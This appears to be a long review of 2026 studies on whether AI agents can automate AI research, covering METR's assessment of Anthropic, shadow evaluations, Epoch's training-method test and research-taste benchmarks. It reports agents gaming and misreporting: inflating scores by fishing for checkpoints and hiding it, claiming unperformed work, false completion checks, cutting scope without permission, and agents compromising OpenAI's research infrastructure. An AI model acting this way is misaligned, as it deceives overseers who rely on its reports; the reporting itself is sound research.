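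METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

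METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than 1.9 times. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, however, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

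Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even a 12-fold speedup on half of a job makes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast if the other half takes as long as before.

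Anthropic used the models mostly as assistants, although METR saw signs that they would soon contribute more on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. No task that Anthropic measured ran without people, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, as The Rundown AI points out.

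OpenAI's evidence of faster progress is weaker. From August 2025, its models gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the Epoch index. That is only about 17 per cent more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured for leading models since late 2024. Even that difference may not be real, because the two indexes use different benchmarks and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version.

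Outsiders can check little of METR's work. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

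That reason is plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret. That judgment is easier to trust because METR could say where redacted evidence had affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz also writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration. They were therefore probably not looking for a reason to report it.

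METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public one understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for the risks of automated research.

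### Who directed and checked the work

OpenAI's researchers set the problems, and its leaders chose the larger aims. Agents set some small tasks themselves when they started other agents and gave them parts of a job. Codex also began to influence which ideas people tried in pretraining.

Researchers decided what counted as success for their own requests, often without writing it down. The AI judge then had to work out from the records whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI's success rates therefore depend on the judge's interpretation of what the researchers wanted.

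Researchers could step in at any time and often did, but a person with 16 agents running cannot follow them all closely. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train them. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

People reviewed the agents' work before using it on a larger scale, and decided whether to release a model. This oversight can become a heavy burden. OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, but had to withdraw three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. It also revised fourteen others. OpenAI produced its figures on research agents itself, while METR checked Anthropic's progress from inside the company but could publish only part of what it saw.

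## Agents given an unpublished research question and left to answer it

OpenAI's researchers gave their agents separate tasks and judged the results themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more of the work. For each of two AI papers that were not yet public, they gave an agent six days to answer the paper's central question. They then asked the papers' authors to grade the results, and the authors rejected both.

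### Why the papers' own authors did the grading

Most tests of how well AI does research use verifiable tasks, in which an agent must improve a score such as the accuracy of a small model. These tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they leave out the open-ended parts of research, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again.

Some developers instead submit AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same set of that year's papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Generating a paper is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

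Kirgis and colleagues call their alternative a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original team without seeing that team's paper. The agent can't have learned the findings in training, and it can't look them up online. The graders have spent months on the question, so they can judge an answer in more depth than a reviewer with only a few hours. The drawback is that they know an AI wrote the paper they are grading, and they already have their own answer.

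### Two questions, six days and $3,000

The first question came from a team that included David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute. Language models have fairly stable patterns of behaviour, or "personas", such as being cheerful or cautious. The team asked whether researchers could describe these as positions in a space of traits, and control them by changing the strengths of the model's internal connections. The agent had to produce a method, find out whether the traits could be adjusted independently, and test at least one behaviour it had not trained for.

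Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his co-authors supplied the second question. It concerns models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. A hospital might use one to predict which new patients will need intensive care, based on the records of past patients. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the predictions may get worse without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly, and it had to work before anyone knew which predictions were wrong. The design also had to use something particular to this kind of model.

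Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on running the model, rented graphics processors (GPUs), a Linux computer and full web access. Each could also start other agents to help it. One of these helpers saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. Three outside AI tools also offered reviews.

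People intervened three times but gave no advice on either research question. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw, added a sixth day when the agents finished with drafts below their own standard, and asked for a rewrite because the papers were so hard to read.

### Sound engineering, rejected papers

The authors graded the papers on NeurIPS's scales:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
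| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa could not see why the agent had chosen its five traits or its way of measuring them. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of it, so a model could score well by picking up the vocabulary alone. Nguyen thought the TabPFN agent's alarm largely repeated two existing methods. The alarm also did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

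The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the faults they met, including one that kept crashing four rented machines. This surprised the project's collaborators. Before the runs, nine of the eleven who responded had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The rejections surprised them less, since their median forecast was a 30 per cent chance that the agents would produce a paper the authors would accept.

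Both graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses began to fail.

### Five ways the agents failed

The logs of the two runs show where the agents went wrong. The TabPFN agent wrongly judged that it had answered the question. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none gave a useful warning, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A few failures on mostly artificial data leave many other signals untested, and the agent's own reviewer pointed out that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the claim.

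Criticism of this kind seldom led the agents to redesign anything. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject". The agents usually responded to serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. By the end, the reviewing agent criticized the Personas paper for containing 40 lines of hedging against imaginary reviewers. The reviews included the main objections that Africa and Nguyen later raised, but also many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents also cited the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

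The agents' third failure was not abandoning dead ends. The TabPFN agent had ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, it could have started a helper that knew nothing of the failed attempts. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had no answer, but they did not stop it from looking for a seventh approach first.

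Both agents also spent less than half of their money, although they could check their budgets at any time and were encouraged to use them. They spent $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents estimated time by human standards because they had learned from human writing, and did not account for their ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

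Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent could get one paid review from the best of the outside tools, but only one did. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and NeurIPS could have rejected them unread for that alone. On a long job, the software has to condense earlier material to fit what a model can handle at once, and instructions can get lost. The fault in OpenClaw made this worse by forcing 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the other, and each restart lost some of the material the agent had been working with.

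Kirgis's team disagreed about the underlying cause. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become locked into their early conclusions.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To test whether OpenClaw had caused these problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. They added a loop that restarted the agent with a new review whenever it stopped early.

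By contrast, this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours of its time unused. Most of the money went on trying one hypothesis after another, and only a few hundred dollars remained when it began to write. Its experiments were again too small to support its conclusions, and it made no new contribution. It did find a dataset that contained a real change and that the earlier agents had hardly used.

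The repeat with Codex makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds in general, because the team spent less time adapting Codex to the task and both scaffolds were general-purpose tools.

### Two papers, informed graders and older models

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If an agent had a 30 per cent chance of writing an acceptable paper, as the forecasters thought, it would fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The logs are better evidence than the grades, because they contain the same mistakes in three runs on two questions.

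The graders' own papers may have biased their judgement. Africa wrote, in a side comment he would have left out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could lose marks this way for taking a good but different approach. The bias probably did not decide the result here, because the AI reviewers made many of the same objections without having seen the original papers. Their agreement is only partial support, however, because both agent-written papers were poor, so nobody could tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

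It is uncertain whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. If they can, developers could use their verdicts as scores in reinforcement learning and train agents on open-ended questions much as they now train them on code.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team acknowledges that its members are known for their views on self-improving AI. According to the paper, some of them think self-improving AI is unlikely to lead to runaway progress soon. They recruited collaborators who disagreed and published the reviews, along with the agents' logs where the original paper was already public. They also want critics on the core team of future studies.

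Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the only direct evidence on the latest models comes from a different kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This result makes a sudden jump to independent research less likely, but a model could fail at office work for reasons that have little to do with research.

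### Epoch AI's test with a known answer

A team that knows how well a human answer performs can compare an agent's answer with it instead of relying on a grader's opinion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. People had recently invented Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were trained too early to know about it. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked it for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

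GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved, on a generous reading, 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the existing method (if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's would score 53.5), but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note, so this result may understate what the underlying model could do.

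Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best score from many runs usually overstates how well the method works. If this chance variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 points too high, a false gain equal to 15 per cent of SDPO's gain in the example above. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report omitted its reruns. Both models also presented borrowed methods as new in their reports.

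Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning that the idea was not its own. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 did not match the original score even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out, which is somewhat at odds with the competent engineering in the shadow evaluations. Getting a new training method to work may require many small judgments that a standard experiment does not.

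### Fifteen open problems from scientists

Epoch's test covered one method, and the shadow evaluations covered two questions. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 open problems from ten scientists, nearly all with links to US national laboratories. The fields included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions it would have to meet. One wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum method could tolerate before its output failed.

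The agents received these conditions in advance, along with the original paper, code and data. They had no time limit, and a loop could restart each agent up to five times to improve its work. The task was more closely specified than the shadow evaluations, since the scientists said what would count as success, but about half the problems still required the agent to decide which experiment would answer the question.

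An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked every submission four times against two lists. One contained the scientist's conditions and the files the agent had to supply. The other covered integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper matched the experiment records. A submission was valid only if it passed every item on both lists. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions was valid.

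| Agent | Passed every integrity item | Share of items passed on the scientist's list | Met at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 84% | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 80% | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 75% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 71% | 2 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 60% | 0 of 15 |

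The other three agents, which ran on open-weight models, passed between 44 and 53 per cent of the items on the scientists' lists, and none of their submissions passed every integrity item.

A score of zero makes the agents look more alike than they were. An agent with an independent 84 per cent chance of passing each item on a 20-item list will pass all 20 only about 3 per cent of the time. Inadequate files or records were a problem in 128 submissions, but they do not account for the whole result, because 83 submissions missed scientific targets that the scientists had set. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have contributed to its lead.

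The integrity failures are more worrying, because 114 submissions had at least one. In 90 the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Opus 4.8 failed the integrity list on all 15 problems here, although Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating by it. But they looked for agents hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper more convincing, while the integrity list also covered careless mismatches. In the Personas run, Opus 4.8 ran a fair comparison that overturned its main claim, so its failures on the 15 problems may include a good deal of carelessness. Epoch's two models are a clearer case of cheating, because their working notes show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores.

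Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that the agents had been too lenient with their own work in 58 of them. Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for starting the experiments included only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment was done, but took the list of experiments from the first program, so the check reported 41 of 41 complete when four planned experiments had never started.

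In 34 of the 64, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall without fixing it, as the TabPFN agent had done. In 21, it cut the work down without permission. More time did not seem to help. On average, an agent did no better on the problems it spent longer on, although those problems may also have been harder.

### Papers that passed review

Some AI-written papers have satisfied reviewers. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. Its system, The AI Scientist-v2, had produced the ideas, experiments and text. Reviewers did not know who had written the papers, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana withdrew that paper, as it had agreed in advance.

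Sakana's researchers chose the workshop and picked the three papers from a larger set that the system had written. They therefore decided which work was good enough, a task that the agents in the shadow evaluations had failed at. Workshops also usually have a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference. Luck could have helped too, since the NeurIPS experiments suggest that reviewing is erratic. If a weak paper has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, at least one of three such papers will get in about 49 per cent of the time.

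The company Intology reported a stronger result that year, when the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for research on language and computing, accepted a paper by Intology's system, Zochi. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. These two papers show that an AI system can sometimes produce publishable research with this kind of help, but not how often it does so, which somebody handing over a question would need to know.

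Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a larger project, in which 936 agents each published a study over 12 weeks on broad themes that people had chosen. In a blind comparison with recent papers by people, the agents' work scored higher for experimental rigour and clarity. But only 20 per cent of it introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers. The agents had chosen their own hypotheses, so the lack of novelty may come as much from the questions they chose as from how they answered them.

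The rating for rigour also needs some caution. The study found that agents overlooked errors in their code, and that running the code exposed flaws that text-only reviews had missed. Many of the submissions to Into the Unknown described careful experiments that their code did not carry out.

### Pro² Agent's record of what is in the way

Better scaffolds might correct some of these faults. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, started from the observation that research agents usually track their code and its scores, but not why a task remains difficult. Such an agent can keep making sensible small changes to an approach that will never work.

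Their agent keeps a list of the obstacles it has found, with the evidence for each. Beside every obstacle it lists possible solutions, and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. To choose the next experiment, it calculates a priority:

priority = confidence ÷ (earlier attempts on this obstacle + 1)

If the agent has 0.8 confidence in a solution but has already tried to overcome that obstacle three times, the solution's priority is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2. A solution with only 0.5 confidence, for an obstacle the agent has never worked on, has a priority of 0.5 and goes first. Lenat's program AM also ranked its tasks by score in 1976, but this formula adds a penalty for repeated attempts at the same obstacle.

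The agent then changes one thing at a time. If the result improves by at least as much as the agent predicted, it keeps the change and raises its confidence. Otherwise it restores the earlier code and lowers its confidence. By the end of a run, the record lists each main obstacle as resolved, unresolved or beyond the available resources.

In one task, the agent had to turn pictures of molecules into a standard chemical notation. It identified two obstacles: shrinking the pictures blurred the chemical bonds, and a single wrong symbol could ruin the rest of the answer. Cropping the pictures and using a higher resolution cut the average error from more than 15 characters to 4.61. To address the second obstacle, the agent made the model check its answers against the rules of chemistry, which cut the error to 1.73. In another task, the agent tried to use reinforcement learning to train a small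 model to solve olympiad-level mathematics. The model never produced a correct solution to learn from, so the agent recorded the obstacle as unresolved and stopped adjusting the settings.

Chen and colleagues tested the agent on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning contests. It reached the standard for a medal in 70.7 per cent of them with 24 hours per contest and 76 per cent with 48 hours, the highest rate anyone had reported on the full set. On a smaller set of 22, they removed parts of the record to see how much each contributed:

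| What the agent kept track of | Medals after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Code and scores only | 56% |
| Obstacles and solutions, without evidence | 77% |
| Obstacles and solutions with evidence, never updated | 83% |
| The full record, updated after each experiment | 89% |

All four versions used the same models and tools, so the gain came from the record. This weakens the case that the failures in the shadow evaluations were due to fixed limits of the models. Kirgis's team had tried to improve its scaffold by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of earlier failures. That had little success, but one unsuccessful redesign doesn't rule out a better scaffold.

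However, every contest in MLE-Bench has an automatic score. Pro² Agent can raise or lower its confidence after each experiment because it can see from the score whether the change helped. The Personas agent had no score for whether its traits were worth studying. Nobody has yet shown that a record of obstacles helps an agent with that kind of question.

### Who set the questions and who judged the answers

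People set every question. The papers' authors wrote the two for the shadow evaluations, Epoch's staff chose the training problem, and the scientists proposed the 15 follow-ups. The agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments. The TabPFN agent also changed its problem to one that was easier to finish. It was asked for an alarm and instead argued that nobody could build one.

Success in the shadow evaluations meant writing a paper good enough for a leading conference, a standard the agents had to work out themselves from a review form. Into the Unknown defined success through lists of specific conditions. Claude Opus 5 drafted the lists from answers given by the project's scientists, who then made 112 edits. Epoch's standard for success was the gain that people had already achieved.

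Kirgis's team stepped in three times but left the research decisions to the agents. The agents worked on rented computers and had few ways to do harm, but one saved a password-like access token in its files, where anyone who could open them could have found it.

In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers checked the drafts and the papers' authors gave the final verdict. Into the Unknown relied on an AI judge, and people read a sample of the logs. At Epoch, researchers had to check each result themselves because the agents' reports were misleading. If every report needs that much checking, an agent that works alone for six days may save its user much less time than it seems to.

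## Choosing the research question: tests of AI judgment in 2026

Most of the agents in those studies worked on questions that people had written. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Fujimura, a researcher at Otsuma Women's University in Tokyo, let the agent choose the question as well. In earlier demonstrations, people had chosen the area of research and picked which papers to show. Fujimura also set the area, in a sentence or two, but published the paper from every run that counted.

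### How the agent chose a question

The research agent was GPT-6.1 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex software. It ran its computations on a laptop and had 12 hours to produce a first draft. Its instructions set out this procedure:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind. The agent may still choose one of them, but cannot give it more than 2 out of 5 for being non-obvious.
2. List at least six technologies that became possible only around 2024 or later, and describe what each can do without naming it. Look outside computer science for people who could not make some judgment until this became possible. Write at least twelve questions about such cases, with no technology or field supplying more than a third of them.
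3. Revise or discard a question if the study would work without the new technology, if somebody has already applied it to the same problem, if the answer follows from definitions, or if no public data could show whether the AI's judgments were right. Discard it if the technology is unavailable, or if no possible answer would change anyone's decision.
4. Search for earlier work on the best five questions, try out the best three briefly, and score every question from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.
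5. Send the best five, without their scores, to GPT-6 Astra for criticism, and decide which points to accept.
6. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. If its feasibility score is 2 or less, narrow it and score it again.

An idea can score at most 25 in total, or 22 if it is one of the first three, so the procedure discourages obvious questions without excluding them. AM's interest scores came from formulas Lenat wrote, but this agent supplied its own scores and only had to give a one-line reason for each. Nothing enforced the checks either. In one run, the agent kept a question about weather forecasts after noting that somebody could have studied it before 2024.

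### How a sentence changed the questions

Fujimura developed the procedure over 13 trial runs, changing the instructions between them. The table gives six of these runs.

| Run | What the instructions said about the area | What most candidate questions concerned | What the agent chose to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Mathematics (2 of 2) | A version of the birthday problem in probability |
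| 4 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | AI or tools for AI agents (9 of 16) | Unnoticed errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| 6 | Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | AI behaviour or research practice (16 of 19) | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| 9 | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | Computer systems (11 of 15) | Document retrieval |
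| 11 | No set field, with societal problems suggested | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Measuring PFAS, a group of pollutants, in drinking water |
| 13 | Societal problems, starting from recent technologies | Societal problems (15 of 15) | Machine translation of Japan's new weather-warning names |

In the tenth run, 7 of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions had limited resources of this kind, and the agent seems to have turned its own working conditions into research topics.

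Fujimura then removed the field of computer science from the instructions and added a sentence inviting research on "discovering societal problems using open data". The next run used the same model and environment as the previous two, but none of its 15 candidates matched any of theirs. The added sentence may not be the only reason, because the new instructions also named different readers and told the agent not to base its topics on its resource limits. The run also doesn't show what an agent does with complete freedom, because Fujimura replaced one area with a hint about another. The first run came closest to complete freedom. The agent thought of two ideas, picked one and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours.

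The choice of model also affected the questions. The instructions for the trial runs were in Japanese, and when Claude Opus 5.5 did the research in the thirteenth run, 14 of its 15 questions used Japanese institutions and data, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol's questions never did.

The shifts are large and all follow the wording, although these were not controlled experiments. Somebody who sets only "the area" may therefore be defining much more of the problem than it appears.

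### Five papers and their AI reviewers

Fujimura translated the instructions into English, fixed them and reported five runs. The agents asked whether satellite data could show changes in tree cover, how much published forecasts show about the chance that several places will be hot at once, and how to track the diversity of Swiss crops. The other two questions were about American wetlands. Choosing a question took 33 to 72 minutes, and no person gave advice on the research.

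The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but they kept returning to the same data and topic. One set of satellite data came up in all five runs and in four of the chosen studies, and the first idea in every run was about heat. The procedure partly explains this repetition, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public data to test them against.

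GPT-6 Astra's criticism changed the agent's method every time, but never its choice of question. In the Swiss study, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its estimates against the same map, which would have hidden the map's errors. After the criticism, the agent switched to farmers' declarations of what they grew.

Claude Opus 5.5 then reran each first draft's calculations and reproduced the numbers. Its most serious criticism concerned the last wetland study, in which scrambled satellite data had worked about as well as the real data. The agent had planned this comparison itself but ignored it in the abstract. In the final version, the agent stated that it had not shown any benefit from the satellite data.

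Two more AI models reviewed each finished paper twice. Gemini 4 Argon gave an average score of 5.4 out of 10 and rated all five papers good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder gave an average of 4.1 and confidently rated the paper as workshop quality in only three of its ten reviews. They rated the research questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5, respectively. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the model judged that the study's design made its main answer partly predictable.

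No person has yet judged the papers or checked these AI reviewers against human decisions. Fujimura also decided to count the first of the five runs after seeing the results of three later ones. The runs are good evidence that an agent can find a question and carry it through to a paper, but hardly any evidence that the questions were worth asking, and Fujimura calls this the weakest part of the system.

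### Comparing proposals with what people went on to publish

One way to judge a machine's research taste is to check whether it chooses the same questions as researchers. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

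The first comparison used the works that each document cited. If a proposal and a paper each cite 40 works and share 10 of them, they cite 70 different works in total, so the overlap is 10 ÷ 70, or 14 per cent. For the second comparison, a language model summarised each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another model judged which of these matched. Rare matches counted for more than common ones.

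Researchers make different choices too, so Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another and used the result as the human level. The agents reached about 26 per cent of that level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals brought them only slightly closer.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the problems people work on but seldom arrive at the same approaches. Their figures support the second claim better than the first. People also match one another less often on approaches, because approaches are more specific than problems. Among the 2026 papers on machine-learning systems, 28 per cent shared a problem with another paper and 4 per cent shared an approach. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choosing freely, matched 1 per cent of the papers on their problem and 0.2 per cent on their approach. It therefore did badly at both,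 reaching about 4 per cent of the human level for problems and 6 per cent for approaches.

The agents also covered a wider range of topics when they had help. In research on automated science, papers written by people covered 200 kinds of task. An equal number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered only 36 when the model chose its own topics, but 192 when the software assigned topics and let the agents read one another's earlier proposals. Fujimura's agents had similarly concentrated on a few datasets.

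The six models included none of the leading laboratories' flagships, so stronger models might do better. Within this group, however, the two models whose training data predated all 2026 papers matched more of the published ideas than the four newer ones did.

### Choosing between experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested stronger models on smaller-scale choices. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were given seven language-technology papers from August and September 2026. For each paper, a model working alone or as a team proposed five cheap experiments that might show whether a larger study was worthwhile. The model or team then forecast the results and ranked the experiments. Other agents attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and produced results for 412.

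AI judges found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. About two-thirds of all the experiments extended the original paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5 per cent opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all put the same check first, both when working alone and in teams.

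The agents were less good at choosing from their own lists. Their first choice was the experiment the AI auditors valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. This was only 3 percentage points better than always taking the experiment the agent had written down first (95 per cent confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank the experiments in roughly the order they had written them.

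Kanke scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An 80 per cent forecast of something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The agents averaged 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by always forecasting the usual success rate, so they had some ability to predict what would work. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five descriptions, forecast about as well as the agent that had read the code and searched the literature.

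AI models gave all of these verdicts, and no people proposed experiments for comparison. The ranking result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the auditors may share the agents' bias toward obvious experiments.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested how models choose what to do after a study is finished. Trehan and Chopra, from the group Lossfunk, made 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers. In each pair, one step came from the paper's authors and the other from a similar paper. The researchers showed each pair to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

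The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They chose the other direction both times in 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. In the remaining pairs, their answer changed with the order of the two directions. When the models disagreed with the authors, there was often a recognisable reason. In one case, for example, the authors wanted to build their method into existing software, while GPT-5.2 Pro preferred to test whether it worked more generally.

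In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61.1 per cent of their answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so this figure is not comparable with the models' scores. If each order were scored separately, the model that agreed most with the authors would have chosen their direction about 75 per cent of the time. The people answered only 23 of the 80 pairs, but the pilot provides no evidence that they were better at guessing what the authors wanted.

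### Beating experts at a fixed problem

Models look much stronger when someone else has chosen the problem. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each of eight AI research tasks, and the best attempt on each became the baseline. Experts and models designed the experiments, and the same coding agent ran all of them, so programming skill made little difference.

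Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing experts and AI models needed to reach a given score. If the expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

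This is only part of research taste as Jaffe and Sherburn define it. Their definition includes choosing interesting problems, but every task in TasteVal supplies the problem, the data and a quick, reliable score. They list the choice of problems among the things they did not measure, and warn that forecasts based on their results will predict progress that is too fast if that skill improves more slowly than the skills they measured.

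On four tasks, the models also had to work without the scoring rule and figure out for themselves what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts were never tested without the rule. Still, a drop is what one would expect if part of the models' skill lies in following a clear score.

The results of TasteVal and rTaste are compatible. In TasteVal, a model sees the result of each experiment before it designs the next, so it can recover from a poor choice. Kanke's agents had to rank their experiments before running any. Choosing a research question is more like the second case, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the question was a good one.

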